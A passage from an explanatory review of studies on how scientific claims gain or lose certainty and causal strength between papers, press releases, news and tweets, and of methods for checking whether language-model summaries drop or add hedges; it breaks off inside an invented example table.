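Another of the 15 differs from its abstract in a way that a certainty score doesn't measure. The news finding reads "Long-term PPI use may increase the risk of hip fracture", where PPIs are a type of drug for stomach acid. The word "may" makes it sound more careful, but according to the abstract, the risk rose only with short-term use and there was no association for long-term use. Either the journalist reversed the result or the sentence was about something else.

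Some of the difference may also come from how Pei and Jurgens extracted the findings. They removed news paragraphs that contained quotations, along with any caution a scientist had expressed to the journalist in them. They found that abstracts more often framed their findings with certainty, but only the abstracts had kept reporting phrases such as "we conclude that". Their finding that journalists are vaguer about numbers, writing "roughly" where the abstract gives a figure, is less likely to be affected by this problem.

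*UMSI researchers find journalists temper (un)certainty in science communications* (2022), the University of Michigan School of Information's news item about the study, reports that journalists "tend to temper, not exaggerate, scientific claims". That conclusion is strong for a result of 0.03 points, and the study did not measure causal exaggeration. Pei is more careful in the same item, calling the model "good enough for large-scale analysis, but not perfect".

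### Four kinds of change in 800 pairs

Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, had people label causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism in 800 pairs of findings. Each pair matched a finding from a paper in medicine, biology, psychology or computer science with a version from a news story or a tweet. The pairs came from a collection that Wright and colleagues built in 2022. Wührl and colleagues kept only close matches and left out those that were almost word for word the same.

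The annotators were online workers with a degree in the relevant field. For each finding, three of them rated its certainty on a four-level scale, without seeing the finding it was paired with. In the instructions, "Sunscreen prevents skin cancer" is certain, "can prevent" is somewhat certain, "could prevent" is somewhat uncertain and "might prevent" is uncertain. A statistical model combined the ratings, giving more weight to annotators who seemed more reliable.

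The certainty label differed between paper and report in 60% of pairs. The report had the higher label in about 33% of pairs, which leaves about 27% in which it had the lower one. These results were almost identical for news stories and tweets. The most common change was from "somewhat certain" to "certain", and most changes were by a single level.

The result is different when certainty has only two levels, certain and uncertain. Wührl and colleagues report that 15% of findings went from certain in the paper to uncertain in the report, and 13% went from uncertain to certain. Their wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all the pairs or of the pairs whose papers were certain and uncertain, respectively. On either reading, more findings became uncertain than certain, and the difference would be much larger on the second because most papers sounded fairly certain.

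Other features changed more consistently. In news stories, 42.5% of reported findings were more general than the paper's and 28.5% were less general. In tweets, the figures were 67.4% and 16.5%. The kind of relationship changed in 54% of pairs, but only about 14% of news findings and 12% of tweets changed a correlation or a statement of no relationship into a causal claim. News stories and tweets also tended to be more sensational than the papers, especially tweets.

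The annotators agreed poorly, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.20 for certainty and generality and 0.21 for causality. Models trained on the combined labels did only moderately well. Depending on the model, the average F1 was 0.53 to 0.59 over three levels of certainty and 0.54 to 0.57 for causality. For generality, the better model averaged 0.47. Three small language models (Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral), prompted with only the annotators' instructions, scored at most 0.30 on certainty, which is no better than guessing. These three are much weaker than current language models.

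Wührl and colleagues also ran their best programs on 35,150 pairs of findings from papers and news, and 72,032 from papers and tweets. The programs classified most news findings as keeping the paper's causal relationship, and the great majority of tweets as more certain than the paper. In the hand-labelled data, only 33% of tweets were more certain. This difference may be partly because the larger sample was chosen somewhat differently, but the program may also have misclassified tweets as certain because they are short and blunt. Its average F1 for certainty was 0.59 on 108 hand-labelled findings, which is too low to rule this out.

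### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the measures are set side by side:

| Texts compared with the paper | Change counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 university press releases, 2011 | Any step up the seven-level causal scale | 33% stronger |
| The same press releases, reanalysed | The same, with "associated with", "linked to" and "may" merged | 19% stronger |
| 6,244 press releases, 2008–2020 | Only correlation in the paper, direct causation in the release | 22% stronger |
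| 261 news stories, 2011 | Any step up the seven-level causal scale | 39% stronger |
| 6,586 news findings | Average expressed certainty, six levels | 0.03 points lower |
| 800 news findings and tweets | Expressed certainty, four levels | 33% higher, about 27% lower |

The first two rows describe the same press releases. Adams and colleagues (2017) reanalysed them, merging phrases that readers did not rank consistently, and the rate fell from 33% to 19%. A difference of ten points between two studies may therefore reflect only where each study set the boundaries between its categories.

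Causal strength and certainty can also move in opposite directions, as they did in the news story about magnesium. In an example from Wührl and colleagues, a paper found a correlation between fathers talking to adolescents about their weight and the adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. A report on the paper warned that parents who talk to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. Sumner's coders would have recorded an exaggeration, while Pei and Jurgens would probably have recorded caution.

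Universities write press releases to attract attention, while journalists may add doubts of their own. This difference could explain some of the disagreement, but not much, because Sumner and colleagues found exaggerated causal claims in news stories at least as often as in press releases.

How each study selected its pairs matters more. Yu and colleagues started with papers that made only correlational claims, so any change in causal strength was almost certain to be an increase. Pei and Jurgens required the two texts in a pair to share words, which excluded findings that a journalist had thoroughly rewritten. Wührl and colleagues left out near-identical pairs, which must have raised the rates of change they found. None of these percentages can be read as the share of all science news that distorts its source.

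Finally, unreliable labels can make certainty appear to change when it hasn't. If every report were exactly as certain as its paper, and each text had an 80% chance of getting the right label out of two, the labels would still differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of pairs. Half of these (16% of pairs) would be apparent rises and half apparent falls, which is close to the 13% and 15% that Wührl and colleagues found. This similarity doesn't prove that all their changes are noise, since the accuracy of their combined labels is unknown. But with a kappa of 0.20, a large part of the 60% could be noise.

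Noise of this kind mostly cancels out, so the net change is more informative than the total number of changes. Certainty showed a net rise in about 6% of pairs in one study and fell very slightly on average in the other. Neither result is good evidence that the news generally makes science sound more certain. But tweets that dropped a paper's limits outnumbered those that added some by four to one, which random error is unlikely to explain.

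The evidence on causal claims is stronger. The coders agreed well, and studies using different samples and methods found similar rates of exaggeration in university press releases, roughly a fifth to a third. Exaggeration in releases was also associated with exaggeration in the news in every sample, including the Dutch one.

### Who made the change, and whether it matters

The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news is consistent with journalists copying press officers, and other research shows that science reporters rely heavily on press releases. But Sumner and colleagues point out that some papers may be easy to exaggerate. If a paper on wine and cancer is easy to misread, a press officer and a journalist could each make the same mistake without the journalist ever seeing the release. The studies by Pei and Jurgens and by Wührl and colleagues provide even less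 evidence about who was responsible, because they compare papers directly with news or tweets and leave out the press release.

Scientists usually help to draft university press releases and approve them before publication, so blaming the press officer may also be wrong. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists. The finished text doesn't show who proposed "reduces" or who failed to object to it.

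Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose stories from press releases. The researchers varied only the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat, and neither affected which stories the trainees picked. Observational studies also found similar rates of news coverage for releases with and without exaggeration, but the exaggerated releases may have described duller research. The experiment is therefore better evidence that exaggeration doesn't increase news coverage.

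Comparing texts also can't show whether anyone was misled. A press release's stronger claim may be more accurate if the paper was too cautious. The effect of the wording depends on the reader. Someone who takes "linked to" to mean "causes" will misunderstand a story that reports the paper faithfully, and readers who distrust health headlines may not believe an exaggerated story.

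## Experiments with readers

Researchers can test whether dropping a hedge misleads readers by showing different people the same finding in different words. If they assign the versions at random, a clear difference in the answers must come from the wording. The meaning of the answers depends on the question, though. Some experimenters asked how causal a claim sounds, and others asked how sure the scientists seem or how widely a result applies. Fewer asked whether readers believed the claim.

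### Which headlines sound causal

Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused the other. A typical headline was "being breast fed makes children behave better". Readers judged direct statements, with verbs such as "makes" or "increases", to be the most causal, followed by "can make" and "can increase". They judged "might cause", "linked" and "associated with" to be the least causal, and did not consistently rank one of these above another.

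The readers' groups don't match the levels that coders and programs use:

| Wording | Readers' group | Seven-level scale (Sumner and colleagues) | Four-level version (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drug X is associated with less relapse" | Weakest | 2 | 2 |
| "Drug X is linked to less relapse" | Weakest | 3 | 2 |
| "Drug X might reduce relapse" | Weakest | 4 | 4 |
| "Drug X can reduce relapse" | Middle | 5 | 4 |
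| "Drug X reduces relapse" | Strongest | 6 | 6 |

The four-level version separates "associated with" from "might", which readers treat much alike, and merges "might" with "can", which they tell apart. A program trained on it would label a change from "is associated with" to "might reduce" as strengthening, though few readers would interpret the claim differently. Both coders and readers notice when "may" is dropped from the drug sentence, because this moves the claim from the weakest group to the strongest.

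The scientific distinction between an association and a possible cause still matters. The participants also judged only how causal each headline sounded, so two wordings could sound equally causal but differ in how certain they sound.

Wording affects how people read whole abstracts too. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) reprints the abstract of an experiment with 1,105 readers on cross-sectional studies, which usually measure people at a single time and generally can't show what causes what. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the participants were American graduates, and each read one of 28 real abstracts. Some read the original, with its causal language, others read a version that described only an association, and a further group read the original with a note that such a study can't establish causes on its own.

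People who read causal wording often said that the study provided causal evidence. Associational wording reduced this tendency (regression coefficient −0.3, 95% confidence interval −0.43 to −0.07). Adding a plain sentence about method reduced it by a similar amount (−0.4, −0.56 to −0.19), even though the causal wording stayed in place. Such a note can evidently offset some of the effect of a strong claim.

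### Caveats in news stories

Caveats usually come at the end of news stories, and there was reason to doubt that they would work there. In earlier experiments, people who first read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire kept mentioning the cylinders after learning that the closet was empty. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested whether late caveats are similarly ineffective in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*.

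In one experiment, 164 people read nine short stories adapted from press releases. Each story ended with no caveat, with a general call for more research, or with that call and a specific weakness of the study. About half the participants rated how confident the researchers were, from 0 to 100, and the rest rated how interesting the story was. The general call alone lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points, and the call with a specific weakness lowered it by about 19. Interest changed by less than half a point. Another group found the stories equally easy to understand with and without caveats.

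The second experiment used caveats that made no sense. One story reported that testosterone makes people worse at reading others' feelings. In one version, the words "One caveat to the findings" introduced the fact that testosterone had also increased activity in a certain brain area, which doesn't limit the finding. Across the stories, nonsense caveats lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points. The same facts had no such effect when the story called them exciting. Readers therefore respond partly to the announcement of a caveat, whatever follows it. A summary that keeps the words "one limitation" but gets the limitation wrong could still seem suitably cautious to readers.

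Bott and colleagues also confirmed that their interest question could detect a difference. A more appealing topic raised interest by 10 points, while a caveat changed it by 0.2. Caveats also made no difference in their last experiment, the newsroom test described earlier. The 29 trainee journalists gave 323 reasons for their decisions about releases with caveats, and only 17 concerned the caveat.

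All the confidence ratings measure how confident readers thought the researchers were. Bott and colleagues did not ask whether readers themselves believed the headline, which a reader could do even after noticing that the scientists were unsure.

### A trial with real press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested cautious wording in real health press releases. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of four groups. For the first group, they proposed claims that matched the evidence, such as "may reduce" for an observational study and "reduces" or "can reduce" for an experiment. For the second, they proposed adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both proposals, and the control group got only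 a synonym change. The press offices could refuse the changes. The team then coded 2,257 resulting news items.

The table compares the news in two ways: by what the researchers had proposed, and by what the published press release contained.

| Outcome | Proposed / not proposed | In the release / not in the release |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
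| Main news claims that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| News items with a statement about causality | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |
| Releases that got coverage, by causality statement | 53% / 56% | 66% / 52% |

The random comparison found a statistically significant difference only in headlines. It came from the group with both proposals, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% to 52% in the other groups. One reason the comparison found little is that press offices had already become more careful. Among releases about observational studies, 70% of headlines were suitably cautious without any proposal, compared with 76% with one.

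The larger differences in the right-hand column are correlations, because the press offices decided what to publish. A university that words its releases carefully may also deal with more careful journalists. The causality statements are the most convincing evidence that releases influence the news, because journalists read the releases and such statements almost never appeared in the news unless the release had one.

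The trial also found no sign that matching claims to evidence reduces publicity. With and without the proposal to match them, 55% of releases got coverage. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.7 to 1.3, so a moderate loss or gain is still possible.

### What number does "likely" mean?

Readers who agree that "likely" is stronger than "possible" may still attach different probabilities to each word. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites two works on risk communication: Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2011), on how widely people vary in reading the same probability words, and Jackson and colleagues (2025), who documented substantial mismatches between expert panels and the public.

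Some organisations define the terms they use for uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. A definition shows readers what the writer meant, but only if they know it.

The spread also limits how finely any scale can rank hedges. Terranova and colleagues found an average range of 23 points in English, and only about four ranges that wide fit between 0 and 100 without overlapping. A seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain" must therefore have neighbouring steps that many readers can't tell apart. This limit is rough, since the ranges are probably narrower for extreme words, but it suggests that a checker can fairly reliably rank "will" above "may", and much less reliably rank "probably" above "likely".

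Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave that seven-step scale to nine language models, six of them small open ones, and had them choose a word for each of many simulated predictions. The models usually chose the same word when given the same prediction again, but they sometimes chose a weaker word for a higher probability, even when the prompt stated the probability. The test was lenient in that it checked the order of the words but not whether a model used "likely" for the same probabilities as a reader would.

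Readers also cannot judge the size of an effect from how certain it is that the effect exists. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues write that this caused widespread alarm, largely because the announcement did not make clear that the classification concerns whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk.

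### Claims about whole groups

"Drug X reduces relapse" has no hedge and no mention of which patients it applies to. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is another, and it could mean that all statins do so in everyone or that many do in many people.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how different readers interpret research conclusions. They recruited 192 laypeople, with a bachelor's degree at most, and 240 people with higher degrees, mainly in psychology and biomedicine. Each participant read 18 real conclusions, a third written as generics, a third in the past tense, and a third with "might" or "the study suggests that", and rated on five-point scales how widely each applied and how credible it was. The team also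 asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions, 50 times each.

The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople:

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

When a scientist writes a generic statement for colleagues, laypeople will therefore probably read it as claiming more than colleagues would, and a chatbot will probably read it as claiming even more.

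Across all groups, readers rated hedged versions 0.30 points lower than generics on how widely they applied and 0.14 points lower on credibility. The first result is more surprising because "might" and "suggests" don't specify who benefits. Readers seem to take a hedge as a limit on the population as well as on certainty. Dropping "may" from the drug sentence could therefore make readers apply the result more widely, even if the age limit stays.

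A high rating might mean only that readers thought the sentence claimed to cover everyone, not that they agreed with it. Peters and colleagues accept that their questions did not separate the two. They point out, however, that readers found past-tense versions narrower than generics but slightly more credible, so readers were not simply rating broad claims higher on every question.

When asked how they would report a statistically significant effect of medium size, 64% of the people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the generic. DeepSeek also favoured "suggests", but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, which may help explain why models overgeneralise in summaries. Many people disliked "might", and one wrote that a conclusion with "might" "doesn't need any study at all to say that". The ratings pooled both kinds of hedge, so they can't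 show whether "might" or "suggests" lowered credibility more.

### Confident text written by AI

In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to write a certain and an uncertain version of each of ten tweets about research. In one pair, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of amino acids in the certain version, and "suggests" that it "might potentially enhance" absorption in the uncertain one. Each of 292 people read five certain and five uncertain tweets, and never both versions of the same tweet.

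Readers trusted the hedged versions less than the boosted ones, by 0.39 standard deviations, and were less willing to share them, by 0.22. A model can make readers trust the same finding more by wording it more firmly. But the experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show whether the boosters raised trust or the hedges lowered it.

AI editing may also increase readers' trust in other ways. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with machine-learning expertise research abstracts that were written by people, edited by a small language model, or generated by that model from the full papers. The readers couldn't reliably tell the three kinds apart, but they rated the edited abstracts highest for trustworthiness and clarity, and the fully generated ones lowest. Akpinar and colleagues did not control how confident the abstracts sounded, so the edited ones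 may have seemed more trustworthy because they were clearer. Neither experiment measured whether readers changed their minds about the subject.

### Language models as readers

Some reviewers and conferences now use language models to help assess papers, so how these models react to hedging matters too. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a tentative version of each of 504 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. The confident versions averaged 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters per 1,000 words, compared with 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters in the tentative versions. Six other models then reviewed each version separately and scored it out of ten.

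All six models favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, scoring the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the tentative one higher for 6%. Its average scores for the two versions were only 0.4 points apart, but they fell on either side of the acceptance threshold of 4.5, at 4.6 and 4.2. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident form and 2.8% only in their tentative form. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest preference, scoring the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the tentative one higher for 27%. Its scores also varied the most when it reviewed the same text repeatedly.

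Rewriting alone doesn't explain this. None of the six models showed a significant preference when the team varied whether the English resembled a native speaker's.

Hedges seem to affect the scores more than boosters do. All six models scored the tentative versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions above the originals. In another test with three models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three, while removing boosters had a significant effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the originals had only 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, so the tentative versions differed from them far more than the confident versions did.

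Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the preference a bias because the research is the same in both versions. This argument is only partly convincing. One of their examples changes a method from "preserving" a paper's content to "seeking to preserve" it, and a reviewer who takes those words seriously has some reason to think less of the method. The tentative versions also scored lower than the confident ones on their automatic check of factual consistency (0.90 against 0.97). Still, the result is a warning for anyone who uses a model judge to compare a summary with its source, because the judge may rate a summary higher when it strengthens the source's claim.

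### The case against heavy hedging

If hedges make readers trust a finding less, careful writers may lose readers to careless ones. Stavrova and colleagues looked for this effect in 2.16 million tweets about research, using Pei and Jurgens's model to score each tweet's uncertainty. When a tweet was one standard deviation more uncertain than its user's average, it got about 4% fewer retweets. Users whose tweets were generally one standard deviation more uncertain than other users' got about 10% fewer. Part of the difference may arise because uncertain tweets report less interesting findings, but the experiment with ChatGPT's versions makes it likely that the wording itself has some effect.

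The same experiment found that uncertain tweets seemed less interesting, whereas Bott and colleagues found no loss of interest. Differences in the hedging might explain this. Bott's team left the main claim unchanged and added a caveat at the end, while ChatGPT put "suggests", "might" and "potentially" into a single claim. The questions also differed, since Stavrova and colleagues asked how interesting a tweet would be to other people.

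Earlier experiments on trust, which Stavrova and colleagues review, had mixed results. Expressing uncertainty sometimes lowered trust, but the effects were small and came mostly from verbal hedges rather than numerical ranges. In some studies, expressing uncertainty made scientists seem less competent but more honest. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, found that cautious but causally ambiguous terms such as "predicts" can make a study seem better and more relevant to policy. Such a study may still not show that any policy would work.

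Heavy hedging can also hide a strong result. Readers treat "might" and "linked" much alike, so when a journalist writes that a drug "might" work after a large randomised trial, the evidence sounds no stronger than a correlation. This is why Adams and colleagues, in the press-release trial, proposed firmer wording for experiments as well as softer wording for observational studies. They argue that if writers did this consistently, readers could tell what kind of evidence supports a claim from the choice between "may reduce" and "reduces". Their trial did not test whether readers would learn this distinction.

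## Methods for comparing a model's output with its source

To check a summary against its source, someone first has to turn the annotators' categories into questions about the two texts:

| Category | Source | Output | Question for the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic modality | "may reduce relapse" | "reduces relapse" | Has a possibility become a fact? |
| Condition | "in patients under 40" | No age limit | Does the claim cover more cases? |
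| Evidence | "These data suggest" | "These data show" | Does the evidence sound stronger? |
| Kind of relationship | "is associated with less relapse" | "reduces relapse" | Has a correlation become a cause? |
| Investigation | "We examined whether drug X reduces relapse" | "Drug X may reduce relapse" | Has a question become a finding? |
| Attribution | "The company said that drug X reduces relapse" | "Drug X reduces relapse" | Has one party's claim become the writer's own? |
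| Advice | "These findings may help doctors choose a drug" | "Doctors should prescribe drug X" | Has implied advice become explicit? |

The methods for answering these questions range from comparing lists of words to having a language model judge the output against its source, and most can be used to answer only some of them.

### Comparing the cues

The simplest check is to run a hedge detector on both texts and compare the results. Suppose the source sentence about Drug X contains two hedges and an age limit, and the model shortens it to "Drug X reduces relapse". The comparison will show the two lost hedges but not the lost age limit, because the age limit contains no hedge cue.

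The checker has to compare uncertainty cues claim by claim. Suppose a source states that drug X "may reduce relapse and improves sleep", and the summary states that it "reduces relapse and may improve sleep". Each text contains one "may", so a simple count finds no difference, although the summary has strengthened one claim and weakened the other. Marking the scope of each cue solves this problem, because it links the cue to the claim it makes uncertain.

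Comparing cues also causes false alarms. "May reduce" and "possibly reduces" use different cues to express much the same doubt, so the checker has to treat them as equivalent. A text can also become more certain without losing a hedge. In one of Belem and colleagues' examples, a model changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves". A list of boosters would catch "proves", but to catch all such changes it would have to include every strong verb a writer might choose.

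### Scoring each text, or labelling the pair

Another approach is to score the claim strength or certainty of each text and subtract the source's score from the output's. On the four-level scale that Wright and Augenstein use, the drug sentence is at level 2 (conditional causation) and "Drug X reduces relapse" is at level 3. The difference of +1 indicates exaggeration, while −1 would indicate weakening. But this scale doesn't detect the lost age limit or the change from "suggest" to "show", since neither affects the level.

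A program can also take both texts as input and label the pair as downplayed, the same or exaggerated. Wright and Augenstein compared the two approaches in 2021. They assembled 663 pairs of sentences from the British studies of health press releases, each pair containing one sentence from a paper's abstract and one from its press release. Experts rated the press release's claim as stronger in 144 pairs, weaker in 113 and equal in 406.

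They used 100 of these pairs to train the language model RoBERTa to label pairs directly, and most of the rest to test it. With ordinary training, it labeled most pairs "same" and averaged an F1 of 0.29 across the three labels. Labeling every pair "same" would score about 0.25.

Wright and Augenstein then turned the task into filling in a blank, which is what RoBERTa had originally learned to do. Their method, MT-PET, works as follows:

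1. It puts each pair into a template that gives the scientists' claim, then the reporters' claim, and then the start of a sentence about the reporters' claim with the last word missing.
2. The model predicts the missing word. "Preliminary" counts as downplaying, for example, and "mistaken" as exaggeration.
3. The model also practises on single sentences, filling in a word for the strength of the claim. "Estimated" stands for correlation, "cautious" for conditional causation and "proven" for causation.
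4. The team trains one model per template and uses them to label 7,741 new pairs. A final model learns from the combined labels.

For the scoring approach, they reversed the roles of the two tasks, so that the model mainly learned to rate single sentences. These are the F1 scores for detecting exaggeration:

| Approach | Main training data | Ordinary training | MT-PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the pair directly | 100 pairs | 0.29 | 0.47 |
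| Score each text and compare | 200 sentences | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Score each text and compare | 4,500 sentences | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Scoring each text did better, but the test favoured this method. Wright and Augenstein had derived the correct answers the same way, by comparing the experts' ratings of the two texts. The program also only had to get the direction of the difference right. If the abstract was at level 0 and the press release at level 3, a program that put the press release at level 1 still got credit for detecting exaggeration.

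The programs did best when the abstract made a correlational claim. They had the most trouble when one text made a direct causal claim ("reduces") and the other a hedged one ("may reduce"). The model was small by current standards, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Belem and colleagues found another weakness in separate scores while looking for a way to measure certainty. They had two language models edit 400 scientific findings to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, changing as few words as possible. They then tested whether existing programs could detect the edits.

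A classifier trained on Pei and Jurgens's labels detected when findings became less certain but usually missed when they became more certain. For example, it gave a finding introduced with "suggested" a 0.997 probability of being framed with certainty. Changing the wording to "strongly support" raised the probability only to 0.999, because the first score was already so close to the maximum. A classifier trained on Wührl and colleagues' ratings had the same problem.

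Asking a language model to score certainty didn't help. When Belem and colleagues had gpt-5.4-nano rate each text from 0 to 1, it often gave the original and the edited version the same number, which they think happened because the model lacked a reference point. A checker whose scores saturate in this way would miss more strengthening than weakening, making a set of summaries look more cautious than it is.

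### Testing for entailment

An entailment test checks whether one text follows from another. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual version, in which a program receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the premise as entailing, contradicting or neutral toward the hypothesis. When the test is used to check a summary, the source is the premise and each claim in the summary is a hypothesis.

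Testing whether the source entails the output can catch a dropped hedge but not an added one. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016) cites a scale by the linguist Laurence Horn that runs from "certain" through "likely" to "possible". Something certain is also likely and possible, but something possible need not be likely. Similarly, "Drug X may reduce relapse" does not entail "Drug X reduces relapse", but the reverse entailment holds, since it makes sense to say "it may reduce relapse, and in fact it does".

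A strict test flags a summary that states a claim more strongly than its source does. It catches a dropped age limit, since a drug that works in people under 40 may not work in everyone. It also catches a change from "suggest" to "show", since evidence can suggest something false. But it passes a summary that weakens a claim, such as one saying that drug X "may reduce" relapse when the paper firmly established that it does.

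Running the test in both directions solves this for a single matched claim:

| Source entails output | Output entails source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equally strong |
| Yes | No | Output is weaker or less specific |
| No | Yes | Output is stronger |
| No | No | The claims differ in some other way |

The reverse test does not work for a whole summary, because a summary leaves things out and so rarely entails its source. Even for single claims, the checker has to set reporting phrases aside and compare them separately, because "Drug X reduces relapse" does not strictly entail "These data suggest that drug X reduces relapse."

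In practice, entailment tests may miss a dropped hedge. If a source says "These data suggest that drug X reduces relapse" and a summary says "Drug X reduces relapse", the correct label is "neutral", because the source neither entails nor contradicts the summary. A checker that reports only contradictions would accept it. Most test data also follow common sense rather than logic. A reader who trusts scientists might reasonably infer from the source that the drug reduces relapse, so an annotator might label the pair as entailment. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* proposes a graded alternative, on a scale of very likely, likely, possible and impossible. On that scale, the summary's claim would probably be no more than likely given the source, so stating it as fact goes too far.

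Many programs that check whether summaries are faithful build on entailment, but the tests for them concentrate on errors other than lost hedges. For *BUMP* (2022), people inserted a single error into each summary. The error categories include a wrong predicate, a wrong subject or object, and a wrong time or place. In a separate set, people could insert any error they liked, which might include a lost hedge.

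*Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) describes a program trained on five kinds of artificial error, none of which is defined by a change in certainty. To create a predicate error, for example, a language model makes the predicate or object inconsistent with the source. If the source were "Drug X may reduce relapse", a typical result would be "Drug X increases relapse". A program could learn to detect that error and still accept "Drug X reduces relapse", so good performance on such errors is weak evidence that it detects a missing "may".

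Measures of similarity in meaning are even less suitable. They convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how close the two lists are. Belem and colleagues' edited findings typically had a similarity of almost 1 to the originals. This indicated that the edits had kept the subject matter, as intended, but it also means that a similarity score can hardly detect such edits.

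### Asking a model judge fixed questions

A model judge can also answer a list of questions about the two texts. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write the list. Working from a description of the task, the model proposed five aspects of a faithful summary and wrote six questions on each. One aspect is "certainty calibration", and its questions ask whether the summary:

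- presents a tentative or conditional claim as certain
- adds unsupported confidence with words such as "proves" or "definitely"
- reflects the probabilities in the source accurately
- leaves out hedges such as "may" or "suggests"
- attributes claims to the same people, studies or evidence as the source
- turns a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact

"Drug X reduces relapse" does badly on all six questions. These questions don't cover the age limit, but another aspect includes a question about whether the summary omits a critical condition or limitation. The six questions also barely cover weakening. If a summary changed "reduces" to "may reduce", only the question about probabilities would be likely to catch it.

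The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10, and the program averages the scores for each aspect. The average could be misleading because a 10 would be bad for leaving out hedges but good for reflecting probabilities accurately. A judge that answered literally might give "Drug X reduces relapse" four 10s and two 1s, for an average of 7. A perfect summary would get four 1s and two 10s, for an average of 4. Anyone who reuses the list should either reverse the two positively worded questions, which would widen the gap from 3 points to 9, or tell the judge that 10 always means good.

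Sheth and colleagues tested the method as a whole and did not test the certainty questions separately. They trained a small neural network on English examples to turn the five averages into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, then compared its verdicts with people's on news summaries in eight other languages. With a large Qwen model as the judge, the method had a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 70% when the same model gave a verdict directly. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful summaries that a method classifies correctly.) The network could have reached 75% while giving little weight to certainty.

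Verdicts on whole summaries are also a poor standard for detecting a lost hedge. Benchmarks usually assume that a summary is faithful only if every sentence is, but *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that annotators don't seem to apply this rule. The study had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then compared the results with people's verdicts on whole summaries. The human verdicts followed the average of the sentence judgements more closely than the strict rule for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

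Because the models made mistakes on roughly 10% to 29% of sentences, the team also checked by hand 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had called faithful. They confirmed that 61 were unfaithful, and some of the errors were overstatements.

If an otherwise accurate eight-sentence summary omits one "may" from its source, seven sentences are still correct. An annotator who goes by the overall impression will probably label the summary faithful, and the benchmark will then penalise a judge that catches the mistake.

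### Asking which text sounds surer

Belem and colleagues avoid both separate scores and overall verdicts by asking a model judge to compare the certainty of the two texts directly. If c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change in certainty is

δ = c(output) − c(source)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. The judge doesn't need to put a number on c, only to decide which text sounds surer and whether the difference is slight or clear:

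1. gpt-5.4-mini receives the two texts as A and B, with no indication of which is the source.
2. It reasons about how certain each text sounds and chooses from five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.
3. It then compares the texts again in the opposite order, because model judges sometimes favour a text for its position.
4. If both answers choose the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer counts. If the answers conflict, the pair counts as a tie.
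5. The result becomes a number from −2 (the source is clearly surer) to +2 (the output is clearly surer).

Here is an invented example with ten pairs:

| Pair | Change from source to output | Surer text, source first | Surer text, output first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "may reduce" to "reduces" | Clearly output | Clearly output | +2 |
| 2 | "suggest" to "show" | Clearly output | Slightly output | +1 |
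| 3 | "may lower" to "can lower" | Slightly output | Slightly output | +1 |
| 4 | "probably" to "almost certainly" | Slightly output | Slightly output | +1 |
| 5 | "show" to "suggest" | Slightly source | Slightly source | −1 |
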